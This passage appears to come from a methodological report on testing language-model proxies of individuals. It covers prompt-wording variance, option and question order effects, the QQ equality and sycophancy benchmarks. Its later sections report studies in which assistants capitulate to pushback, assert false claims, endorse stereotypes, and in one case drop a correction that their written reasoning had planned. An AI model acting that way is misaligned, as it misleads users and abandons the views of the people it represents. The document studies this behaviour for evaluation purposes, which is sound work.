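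The sign test counts how many proxies lean each way. If 50 proxies leaned independently, like coin tosses, 33 or more would land on the same side only about 3% of the time, so under the test such a count is evidence of a real preference. But proxies that read the same phrasings don't lean independently, because the phrasings push them all in the same direction. For the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, this shared push has a variance of 0.45/0.40, or a standard deviation of 1.06. Averaging over five phrasings reduces the standard deviation to 0.47, and the difference between two sets of five has a standard deviation of 0.67. With a difference of that size, if every proxy has a 50% chance of leaning one way under one set, every proxy has a 66% chance under the other.

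Adding proxies makes the problem worse. The gap stays where it is, because every new proxy reads the same phrasings, while the test grows more confident. In the results for individual models, ten proxies produced false alarms at most 32% of the time. With 50 proxies the rate was between 31% and 72% for the nine models that didn't always say yes. (Taken literally, the paper's equations give both messages identical pushes, which would cancel out. The false alarms need each set of phrasings to have its own, as the sets in the experiment did.)

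To correct this, Helm and Priebe count wordings instead of proxies as the units of evidence. For each pair of wordings, one from each message, they average the difference over all proxies. They then randomly flip the signs of these averages many times and check how often the result is as large as the real one. With 50 proxies, this permutation test raised false alarms 2% to 8% of the time for those nine models, close to the intended 5%.

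### More wordings or more repeats

The equation suggests a way to split the variation in any set of proxy answers into four parts: person, wording, person-by-wording and replicate. This requires every proxy to answer every wording several times. Comparing the proxies' averages over all their answers shows how the people differ, and comparing the wordings' averages over all the proxies shows the shared push. Subtracting both effects from the average for one proxy under one wording leaves the push peculiar to that pair. The spread among repeats of an identical prompt is the run-to-run variation from the previous section. Some of that variation remains in every average, so a careful analyst subtracts it.

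Nobody can separate the shared push from the peculiar one by questioning Maria's proxy alone, since it takes other proxies to show whether a push is common. For her stance on Rule B this doesn't matter, because both pushes move her answer. If M is the number of wordings and R the number of repeats of each, the variance of her estimated acceptance rate is

σ²_wording / M + σ²_replicate / (M × R)

where the wording variance now covers both pushes, measured on the probability scale. With a fixed budget of calls, M × R is fixed, and so is the second part. Only the first part can shrink, and it shrinks when M grows. Repeats alone can't reduce it at all.

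Suppose the acceptance rate of Maria's proxy averages 60% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The organiser can make at most 100 calls.

| Wordings | Repeats of each | Standard error of her acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16 points |
| 5 | 20 | 8 points |
| 20 | 5 | 6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

The top row has the same 100 calls that looked just about adequate when only the random draw varied. They still measure one phrasing accurately, but that phrasing may be unusual. Using 20 wordings gives most of the benefit. Without a few repeats of each, the organiser can't tell whether two wordings really produce different answers or the proxy's answers just varied by chance.

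Helm and Priebe reach the same advice from how often their test detects a real difference, in this case between sneakers and boots. With 50 proxies on the Mistral model above, the test detected the difference 49% of the time using five wordings with 20 repeats each, and every time using 20 wordings with five repeats each. The comparison puts the smaller set of wordings at a slight disadvantage. Five averages can have only 32 patterns of signs, and the real result and its mirror image always count among those at least as large, so an exact version of the test could never give a probability below 2/32, or 6.25%, and could not reach the 5% level however strong the preference. The variance formula doesn't have this limitation and supports the same advice.

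But the choice of model still affects the answer, however many wordings are used. In the same study, the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model preferred sneakers, while the Qwen model of the same size preferred boots.

### How much wording matters in practice

Some kinds of rewording change a model's output more than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) rephrased a prompt that told a model how to label material about investors. Swapping in synonyms moved the labels by 3.2 percentage points, which was within the noise. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and a version with restructured clauses differed from the other phrasings by 8 to 28 points. The study did not test proxies, so the numbers may not apply to them, but a check that only swaps in synonyms could miss the larger effects.

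Psychologists say a test has parallel-forms reliability if two versions meant to measure the same thing give the same result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research with language models, treats sensitivity to surface wording as a failure of this reliability. It cites work in which changing details such as option labels and the order of definitions made models switch answers more than 70% of the time. That is an upper figure from one task and shouldn't be assumed to hold for others.

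*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* provides the most direct measurement for simulated people. It reran two classic psychology studies with the three versions of a demographic prompt described earlier, which also word the task instructions differently. One study tests whether an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it (anchoring). The other compares how comfortable students are with campus drinking to how comfortable they think their peers are. The score is the estimated probability that the simulated and human groups support the same conclusion. For comparison, the researchers also varied the agents' design, from no description to a bare instruction to play a participant, then demographics, then a full life story.

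| Model and study | Range across three wordings | Range across four agent designs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, anchoring | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| Mistral Nemo, campus drinking | 6.0 points | 13.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, anchoring | 1.3 points | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, campus drinking | 13.3 points | 24.4 points |

Wording mattered less than design in every row, which is somewhat reassuring. But a range across four items tends to be wider than a range across three even if nothing else differs, so the top row shows hardly any contrast. Some of the wording ranges may also be noise. The standard errors the paper gives for these models' overall scores imply an error of nearly 5 points on a typical single study, which alone could produce three of the four wording ranges.

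The larger limitation is that these scores describe groups. If a new wording turned a hundred simulated students from yes to no and a different hundred from no to yes, the group's conclusion could stay the same, but an agreement would lose the acceptances of a hundred people and gain those of a hundred others. Group scores can pick up part of a shift that people share, but they mostly average away shifts peculiar to one person.

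*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* measured how far the log odds of an answer move when a single attribute in the description, such as risk tolerance, changes. It used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all six models tested this way, patterns learned under earlier wordings and reused unchanged predicted responses to new questions less well than patterns learned under the new wording. The paper also estimated how strongly training had amplified the effect of each attribute. These estimates correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 between old and new wordings, but most of that came from the average amplification, and without it the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt, or the country it mentioned, often left the patterns usable.

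So phrasing can change how much a fact about Maria counts. A result in Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl's *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) may explain why. They gave three models some of a real person's questionnaire answers, had them predict the rest, and compared them with a crude rule that picks whichever answer reads most like one the person has already given. The models usually predicted better than the rule, but on a survey about light electric vehicles, with only a fifth of the answers known, they did no better. A model with little relevant material may be relying on the resemblance between questions. If that is right, rewording a question could change which of Maria's earlier remarks the model uses. "Hide bad news" resembles what she said about lying, and "spare a user bad news" resembles what she said about her mother. The study didn't test this explanation, but it fits the finding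 that phrasing matters a lot when profiles are short.

Changing the format of a prompt should affect the results when it also changes the information the model receives. *Synthetic Personalities* built proxies of 500 members of a German household panel from either a written summary of each person or the raw record of questions and answers. When all the available answers were included, the raw record gave higher accuracy with every model tested. Because a summary leaves out details, this difference isn't evidence that the proxies are fragile. Zhang and Ma added a target date or background on COVID-19 to the prompts of their digital twins and found highly similar performance across 16 waves of a survey. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the individual answers stayed the same, because a twin can lose one correct answer and gain another.

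### Comparing proxies with people

The main evidence that language models handle rewording well comes from Moore and colleagues. Their dataset has 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, and they measured how much a model's answers vary across paraphrases of the same question. Identical answers score 0, and a complete switch between support and opposition scores about 0.46. They also gave 81 people every paraphrase of a question. Most wording experiments on humans, like Rugg's, give each person only one version, so they can measure the average effect of the wording but can't show whether Maria herself would switch.

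Models with at least 34 billion parameters were at least as consistent as the human participants. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones. This matters because people only need an elaborate agreement about rules that some of them dispute.

The comparison favours the models because the researchers could read the probability a model gave each option, but saw only the answer a person chose. A model that gives "accept" a probability of 60% under all five paraphrases of a question therefore counts as perfectly consistent. A person with the same 60% chance each time would give at least one differing answer 91% of the time, even if the wording had no effect on them. Memory may make people look more consistent, since those who see five versions of a question may notice and stick to their first reply. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

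Later work has narrowed what the result supports. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared short and long answers. They inferred how much weight models gave to 301 values, first from brief choices in everyday dilemmas and then from the order of arguments in longer replies. The two sets of weights correlated only weakly, and so did weights from replies with different numbers of arguments. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and some mismatch was likely anyway because choices and argument order are different kinds of measure. Still, the weak correlations are a reason to doubt that a proxy's one-word vote summarizes the case it would make in a discussion.

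Neither study had the models imitate an individual, so both describe the models' default answers. A proxy that ignores Maria's interview and gives the default answers will be as stable as those answers are.

People and models differ most clearly when options are reframed, and the models are sometimes steadier. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were to save 200 for certain or to take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, only 22% chose the certain option. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* tested simulated participants on this task, among others, and most versions favoured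 the certain option under both descriptions.

The models weren't always steadier than people. Another task describes a company chairman who knowingly causes a side effect, harmful in one version and helpful in the other, and asks whether he caused it intentionally. Among people, 82% said yes to the harmful version and 23% to the helpful one. The medians for the simulated groups were 95.7% and 0%. The two versions describe different facts, so some change in the answers is legitimate, but the models' answers changed too much.

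Whether a proxy should copy Maria's reaction to framing depends on what the proxy is for. A forecast of how she will fill in a questionnaire has to include the reversal. An agreement based on what she would accept after reflection arguably shouldn't, because she has no reason to treat 200 saved and 400 dead as different outcomes, and she might well be embarrassed to learn that she had. A proxy that gives the same answer to both descriptions would then match her behaviour less closely, but it might be closer to her considered view. The disease problem is weak evidence that current models can give consistent answers across wordings. It is one of the best-known examples in psychology, so a model may have learned from textbooks that both descriptions deserve the same answer, whereas no textbook covers "withhold" and "respect a user's wish" in Rule B.

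## Changing the order of options and questions

A proxy can give a different answer to the same wording of Rule B because "reject" comes before "accept" or because another question comes first. Reordering the options is always an irrelevant variation, but reordering the questions is sometimes a relevant one.

### The order of the options

When a prompt ends with the list "A: accept, B: reject", the model assigns a probability to each letter. Reversing the list moves "accept" from first to last and usually also changes its letter from A to B. A model can favour a position or a letter, so distinguishing these preferences requires four prompts, one for each combination of order and lettering.

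To measure the effect of order, a researcher runs both orders, translates the letters back into "accept" and "reject", and compares the results. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) uses the flip rate, the percentage of questions whose answer changes. In that study, reordering mostly switched the answer between the few options the model already ranked highest, and the answer changed more often when the model was uncertain.

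Suppose Maria's proxy leans by 0.5 on the logit scale towards whichever option comes last. At temperature 1, it then accepts Rule B 71% of the time when "accept" is last and 48% of the time when "accept" is first. It accepts Rule A 97% and 92% of the time in the same two orders. At temperature 0, it always accepts Rule B when "accept" is last and always rejects it when "accept" is first. The flip rate for Rule B hardly reveals this order effect at temperature 1, because two runs disagree 51% of the time in different orders and already disagree about 45% of the time in the same order. Comparing acceptance rates is more informative when answers vary at random.

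In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) had Phi-3-mini answer World Values Survey questions as members of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They collected 500 answers per question and reversed the response scale for half of them. After they mapped the answers back to a common scale from 0 to 1, the average for most groups was about 0.47 with the original order and 0.26 with the reversed one. Reversing the scale typically moved answers by about 0.20, or 0.6 of a step on a four-point scale, toward the options listed later. Survey researchers also find that people favour later options more often than earlier ones, but the effect is generally modest.

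Williams and colleagues caution that the model's small size (3.5 billion parameters) may be one reason for such strong effects. They also tested versions of the model further trained on Reddit posts from each group. These shifted by 0.13 to 0.30, so the lean probably comes from the underlying model rather than the description of the person.

Larger models seem to be less affected by option order, though not reliably. *QSTN* (2025) summarizes an earlier study of nine models, all of which chose an option more often when it came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more robust to prompt changes in general. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire three times, once with the five options in the usual order, once reversed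 and once shuffled. The table gives the percentage of items that received the same answer in all three runs.

| Model | Same order three times, each item alone | Three orders, each item alone | Three orders, earlier answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 12 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84 | 45 | 91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 37 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 24 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 8 | 26 |
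| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 33 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93 | 54 | 67 |

This measure is strict, since moving one step on the scale counts as a disagreement. But the first column uses the same measure, so most of the drop in the second column comes from changing the order. The models answered more consistently when their earlier answers were visible, which may only mean that they were following those answers.

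These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones look steadier. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that order and labels mostly had small effects on recent models acting as ordinary assistants. The exception was GPT-5-mini, the model that Suchecki and Florès retested. The order of the options shifted its answers to yes/no questions by up to 23.3 percentage points. A good retest score can't rule out this effect if every repeat lists the options in the same order. In *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-mediated communication distorts messages, reversing the options only changed the main measure from 0.570 to 0.584, though individual answers may have changed more.

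Williams and colleagues handled this by using each order for half of the answers. This would work for Maria's proxy at temperature 1, where the average of 71% and 48% is close to the original 60%. At temperature 0, the same method would produce one acceptance and one rejection, which wouldn't show which way the proxy leans. Balancing the order can also reveal that there was little opinion to recover. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which adjusting for order and labels moved models' survey answers towards an even spread over the options.

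### The order of the questions

When several questions share a conversation, the model reads the earlier questions and its own replies before it answers the question about Rule B. An organiser can avoid this with a model, though not with a person, by sending each question in a separate call. But a discussion needs a shared conversation, and so does any agreement in which one rule depends on another. To test whether order matters in those cases, the organiser can randomise the order of the questions and compare the answers to the same question when it comes first and when it comes later.

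The order of questions can change people's answers a good deal. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a Gallup poll from September 1997 about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Clinton was called honest by 50% of respondents when his question came first and 57% when it followed Gore's. Gore was called honest by 68% when his question came first and 60% when it followed Clinton's. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when comparing answers to the first question and 3 points when comparing answers to the second.

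Answering a related question can even change an answer that someone has already given. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked 325 people one question, then a related one, then the first again, and found support for this effect. But Sandhan and colleagues cite research in which the order of the items had little effect on people's personality scores.

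In one study, language models answered a personality questionnaire with the items in three orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo kept their profiles. The profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed significantly, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, asked 843 people and eight open models to rate, from 1 to 4, their support for affordable housing two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home. They randomised the order in the same way for people and models, so that half considered the nearby site first. Among people, support for the nearby site fell 0.285 points more for homeowners than for renters, and the order changed this difference by 0.036, which is indistinguishable from zero.

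Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to the human result, with a contrast of 0.242, but the order of the sites shifted it by 0.367. Since the model answered equally often in each order, 0.242 is the average of two different results, which must have been about 0.06 with the nearby site first and 0.43 with the distant site first. Three other models also showed clear shifts. Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether any model was more sensitive to order than people, and their profiles included only a political party and a housing status.

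A search found no published test of how option order or question order affects proxies of real individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, for example, evaluates such proxies on four questions, none of them about order. The size of these effects is therefore unknown for a proxy based on a two-hour interview, even on current large models.

### The QQ equality

Although order changes people's answers, it seems to do so in a regular way. Take two yes/no questions and ask each half of a sample in a different order. The QQ equality holds if the probability of giving the same answer to both questions, whether two yeses or two noes, doesn't depend on which comes first. Equivalently,

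q = P(different answers, A first) − P(different answers, B first) = 0

QQ stands for "quantum question". Psychologists derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which answering one question changes the state from which a person answers the next. The model doesn't require any quantum physics in the brain.

In the following invented survey, 100 people consider Rule A first and another 100 consider Rule B first.

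| | Rule A first | Rule B first |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 44 | 34 |
| Accept A, reject B | 36 | 36 |
| Reject A, accept B | 6 | 6 |
| Reject both | 14 | 24 |
| **Total accepting Rule A** | 80 | 70 |
| **Total accepting Rule B** | 50 | 40 |
| **Same answer to both** | 58 | 58 |

Acceptance of each rule differs by ten points between the two orders, but 58 people in each order give the same answer to both rules, so q is 0. The same table would result if a quarter of the people repeated their first answer regardless of the second question, and the rest answered the two rules independently, accepting Rule A 80% of the time and Rule B 40% of the time. Kang proves that repetition of this kind always satisfies the equality, so passing the test isn't evidence for the quantum model in particular.

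If people repeated their first answer only when Rule A came first, the second column would have 44 matching answers instead of 58, and q would be −0.14. The equality can therefore reveal an influence that is stronger in one order than in the other, but not one that is equally strong in both. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 22.1% of people gave different answers to the two questions in one order and 22.5% in the other. Kang cites a study of 72 datasets, mostly national surveys, in which the equality held closely.

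Kang then applied it to a language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from historical surveys, three had the names swapped, and five were new. For each pair, Kang recorded the model's probabilities for the first question, inserted each possible answer into the conversation as the model's own, and recorded its probabilities for the second question. Weighting the second set of probabilities by the first gives the probability of each combination of answers. Five pairs satisfied the equality to within two percentage points, and the other 13 violated it.

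Kang warns against reading much into those counts because 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, meaning that more than half of a pair's measured probabilities were within one percentage point of 0 or 100%. So were seven of the eight pairs that Kang repeated with an instruction to answer as a survey respondent. A model that always accepts both rules satisfies the equality trivially, and one that switches a single answer completely when the order changes violates it by the maximum amount. Either result is little evidence of how one answer influences another.

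Swapping the labels A and B between the two options changed the verdict for four of the 13 pairs that used letters. On another pair, q was −0.56 under one labeling and +0.92 under the other.

A model can pass the equality test even when question order changes its answers, so a pass shouldn't reassure an organiser. For one pair of questions asked in one order, the model answered yes to both 39% of the time and no to both otherwise. In the reverse order, it always answered no to both. The equality still held because the two answers matched every time in both orders. Testing a whole group of proxies can also hide violations, because those in opposite directions can cancel out. For an agreement about Rule B, it is more useful to compare each proxy's acceptance rate when the rule comes first with its rate when the rule comes later.

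### When an earlier answer should count

*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* argues that order effects in people are evidence of how judgment works rather than "biases to be corrected away". That may be true of people, but in a hypothetical agreement the organiser chooses the order. An order effect is therefore acceptable only if the earlier material gave Maria a reason to change her answer. For example, a question about patients who must choose a treatment might give her one.

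Earlier answers can also be evidence. If Maria told her interviewer that doctors should respect a patient's wish not to know, her proxy ought to be readier to accept Rule B. Even the proxy's own earlier answers can properly affect later ones, because a person's views hang together. Suppose the proxy answers yes to a question about doctors half the time, then accepts Rule B 90% of the time after a yes and 30% of the time after a no. Its overall acceptance rate is

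0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

which is the same 60% as when Rule B comes alone. The answers depend heavily on each other without any order effect. If asking about doctors first raised the overall rate to 75%, the question itself would have changed something, and the organiser would have to decide whether it gave Maria a reason.

Any single conversation can still mislead. The proxy's answer about doctors was a random draw from a model given only Maria's interview, so it adds no information about her. Yet it pushes the proxy's stance on Rule B strongly one way, and the result can look like a settled principle. Another run might produce an equally coherent version of Maria with the opposite view.

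Sometimes the model copies its earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues falsified the conversation so that every earlier answer was the neutral option, which the models normally chose for only two or three of the 120 items. The two GPT models then chose it for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for all of them. A run of neutral answers doesn't justify being neutral about everything, though it might suggest a cautious respondent.

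Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how a single earlier answer affects a later one in 22 open models with up to about 73 billion parameters. Each model played a randomly selected adult taking a survey. Armstrong inserted a yes or no answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, before a different question about the same thing. In 21 of the models, the inserted answer changed the probability of a yes to the second question by between 6 and 22 percentage points on average.

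Some of that influence is reasonable, since calling chess a sport makes it a little odd to call it mainly a hobby. But if the influence came only from the meaning of the questions, the models should largely agree on its direction, and they did not. The first answer pulled the second towards the same answer in 12% of question pairs in one model and 100% in another. In the 12% model, which Kang had audited, the figure rose to 81% when the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. These tests inserted single-word answers and did not simulate a specific person, so a proxy with a full interview may behave differently. Still, an organiser who rewrites a proxy's setup instruction should test question order again, because the new instruction can reverse the effect of earlier answers.

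## Pressure from the person the proxy is talking to

Nobody disagreed with the proxy in any of the tests so far. When somebody does, the proxy may change its stance because the argument warrants it or because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please whoever it is talking to, regardless of the merits.

### How training on approval can produce agreement

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by training it on human approval. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the assistant until its replies score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters prefer replies that match what the user already assumed, the reward model can learn that agreement is good in general, and further training then amplifies the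 assistant's tendency to agree. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) states formally that sycophancy is a predictable result of the training if, other things equal, a sycophantic reply is more likely to win approval than an honest disagreeing one.

The raters' preference doesn't need to be strong. In the standard mathematical treatment, if a share q of raters prefer the agreeing reply, training moves the model's log odds of agreeing as follows:

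new log odds = old log odds + ln(q/(1−q)) / β

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose q is 55% and β is 0.1. The logarithm is 0.20, so the shift is 2.0, and a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the example shows how a slight lean among raters can become a strong one in the model.

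In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. Across three collections of human ratings, the difference was 10.6 percentage points in the first, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. On false claims about moral and personal matters, raters in the second collection favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in the third slightly disfavoured it. The common claim that people reward flattery and models learn it is therefore true, at best, of some raters and some subjects.

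The same study found two further sources of inappropriate agreement. The first is the written criteria given to a language model that acts as the rater, which developers increasingly use. A small model trained on criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained on criteria that played those values down. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked values likely to have this effect, and among randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The second source is a matching profile of the user, which requires no training. Placing it directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

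A proxy is especially exposed to this pressure because its prompt tells it to be Maria, but the message it must answer comes from somebody else. Raters judged assistants on how well a reply served the person in the conversation, and they had no reason to reward loyalty to someone absent. If Maria's interview conflicts with what the other speaker wants, the model has had more training in satisfying the speaker.

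### Telling capitulation from revision

A model capitulates when it changes its stance under pressure that offers no new reason, and revises when it changes its stance in response to a reason. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant replies that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team lead answers "I need you to take my side", the assistant should keep its view. If the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it was deliberate, the assistant should change its view, and refusing to do so would also be a fault.

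A single conversation can't show which kind of change has occurred, because the proxy might have changed its answer anyway. An organiser can distinguish the two kinds by running many conversations that all begin with Maria's proxy accepting Rule B and differ only in the next message. One third get a neutral request to answer again, another third get a challenge without a reason, and the rest get a challenge with a new reason. Subtracting the neutral group's rate of change from the rates in the other two groups removes the changes that would have happened without disagreement. The figures below are invented.

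| Next message | Proxy switches to "reject" | After subtracting the neutral rate |
|---|---|---|
| "For the record, please state your answer on Rule B again." | 10% | – |
| "I disagree. Are you sure?" | 35% | 25 points |
| "I disagree. Some of these illnesses run in families, and relatives who don't know can't get tested." | 55% | 45 points |

The bare challenge therefore accounts for 25 points of capitulation. The message in the last row also expresses disagreement, so its 45 points include the effects of both the disagreement and the argument about relatives. If those effects add up, the argument accounts for the remaining 20. A proxy that gave way only to reasons would score about 0 for the bare challenge and 20 for the message with the argument. One that gave way to any disagreement would score the same for both, and one that never gave way would score 0 for both.

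The neutral request has to come in the same conversation, with the proxy's first answer still visible. A fresh call would be the wrong baseline because Maria's proxy rejects Rule B in 40% of fresh renderings, more than the 35% under challenge. The test also needs a fair number of runs. With 100 conversations per row, the standard error is about 6 points for the 25-point difference and 7 for the 20-point difference. Since the proxy accepts the rule only 60% of the time, it takes about 500 attempts to collect 300 conversations that begin with acceptance.

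The reason must be new to Maria. If her interview already mentions hereditary illness and she supports the patient's wish anyway, her proxy shouldn't switch when someone brings it up. An irrelevant reason, such as that most assistants come from California, is also a useful comparison. If it changes the proxy's position as readily as the point about relatives does, the model is responding to the form of an argument rather than its content.

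Finally, the organiser should run the whole test in reverse, starting from conversations in which the proxy rejected the rule. If a simple "are you sure?" moves the proxy towards acceptance just as often, its final stance depends mostly on who challenges it. If the question moves it only towards rejection, the model's default may be rejection, and the challenge may only prompt the model to return to it.

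### What pressure does to ordinary assistants

The most striking evidence that current models capitulate comes from assistants that don't represent a particular person. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who keeps arguing. The assistant first answers a question that contains a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The simulated user then objects, one sentence at a time, until the assistant gives in or the conversation reaches 25 turns. Each objection responds to the assistant's last reply and has to contain a new argument. The user can choose among 23 kinds of fallacy or just push back.

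Another model scores how firmly each reply maintains the correct position, from 4 (firmest) to 0. A reply counts as a collapse only if it asserts the false claim as a general truth in the assistant's own voice. A second set of 100 questions asks for advice based on a stereotype. The table gives the percentage of conversations that collapsed.

| Model | False assumption, within 5 turns | False assumption, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
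|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The false-assumption figures include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the assistant didn't give the correct answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the assistants and also played the user and the judge, which may have affected its score. A human checked 100 verdicts and agreed with 88.

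A short test misses a lot. GPT-5.6 Terra never endorsed a stereotype within five turns, but did so within 25 turns in a fifth of conversations. The challenger matters too. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 50% of conversations with the adaptive user and in 20% when the objections came from fixed scripts. Temperature made almost no difference, with the same model's collapse rate between 91% and 93% at all four settings tried. An organiser therefore shouldn't expect Maria's proxy to resist arguments better at temperature 0.

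Emotional appeals weakened the assistants' positions in 44% of the turns that used them. Logical fallacies did so in 20%, about the same as plain pushback (22%). The simulated user chose its tactics as it went, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives little sign that the assistants were mistaking bad arguments for good ones.

The models' written reasoning is further evidence of this. Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning for some of the collapses, and the correct position still appeared in 50% to 89% of these, depending on the model and the kind of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreement would be a lie, and planned a correction that it left out of the reply. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what produced an answer, but in these cases the right answer was evidently still in the conversation. An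 organiser could check a proxy the same way, by looking at whether Maria's reasons are still in the text when her proxy abandons them.

*SPINE* has no neutral condition in which the question is repeated without pressure. This matters little for well-known facts, because an assistant asked the same question 25 times would presumably not switch to the false claim about weight sensors. A neutral condition would matter a great deal for Rule B, where Maria's proxy changes its answer even without pressure.

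Pulipaka and colleagues used conversations that were shorter and more ordinary than a 25-turn cross-examination, with five messages from a simulated user and five replies. Their benchmark, *FIGS*, scores unwarranted agreement separately from warranted empathy, because earlier tests often counted any sympathy for the user as giving in. Of its 500 scenarios, 390 test whether the assistant's judgments follow the evidence, and 110 test whether it acknowledges what the user has said about their feelings and circumstances without exaggerating or overriding them.

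With an ordinary prompt, eight recent models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios about judgment. These rates overstate how often models fail in daily use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, when a test model failed one, kept that version. The most common fault was yielding to pressure, which occurred in 33% of scenarios on average. The opposite fault, refusing to update on good evidence, never occurred. The evidence in those scenarios may have been too easy to accept, but the models seem to err mostly toward yielding.

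An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures of judgment from 64% to 7%, but its failures of empathy rose from 5.5% to 42%. For a proxy, the two scores measure different things. Maria might well say "I can see why this upsets you" to someone and still accept Rule B, so an organiser who wants to know whether Maria's proxy has capitulated should ask for its verdict and ignore its tone.

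A model can also keep its verdict but argue for it less well. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) examines voice conversations in which a model kept to an assigned position while validating the person it was talking to. When the position was further from the model's own baseline, the model hedged and changed the subject more, and engaged less with the substance. Maria's proxy might likewise keep an unusual view but defend it badly, which could put her at a disadvantage in a discussion with other proxies even if her vote never changes.

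Neither *SPINE* nor *FIGS* tests a proxy. Proxies run on the same kinds of models, so the results are good evidence that proxies have the same tendency, but they don't give a rate for Maria's proxy. The rate could be higher, because an assistant explaining traffic lights can rely on a well-documented fact, whereas a proxy has a stance that the model inferred from an interview about other things. Tang and colleagues suggest that assistants resist stereotypes better because training specifically penalises endorsing them. No developer has trained a model to hold Maria's view of Rule B. The rate could also be lower, because playing a character can itself make a model less agreeable.

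### Models that play a character or defend a side

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) study a situation closer to that of a proxy in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They wrote descriptions of 275 invented people, from an asset-stripping financier to a monk who prays for the suffering, and had 13 small models play each of them. Every character answered 4,950 messages in which a user gives an opinion on a subject such as school grades or immigration and asks for agreement. A reply scored 1 for agreeing, 0.5 for agreeing or disagreeing in part, and 0 for disagreeing. Each model also rated how agreeable each character was, using a 40-item questionnaire.

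In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The link was closest in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.87, but the amounts were small. The more agreeable half of its characters averaged 0.09 and the less agreeable half 0.01, while the same model scored 0.36 with no character at all. In all nine models the average character agreed less than the plain assistant. Of the other four, one agreed with everything, and in the remaining three the correlation was negative. (The abstract also claims an effect size of 2.33, but the largest in the results is 1.28.)

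This is mildly good news for proxies, since describing a person to these models seems to help most of them hold a position. But the study doesn't measure capitulation, because the characters answered only after hearing the user's opinion, and any who agreed with it may have done so from the start. The financier and the monk also differ in much more than agreeableness. And because each model rated the characters it played, a high correlation shows that it acted on its own idea of an agreeable person, which may not match how agreeable people behave.

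In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), the profiles describe the user, not someone the model represents. The model speaks as itself or defends an assigned side in a debate. Kelley and Riedl had nine models reply with and without a profile, and a judge model compared the two replies, so a result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

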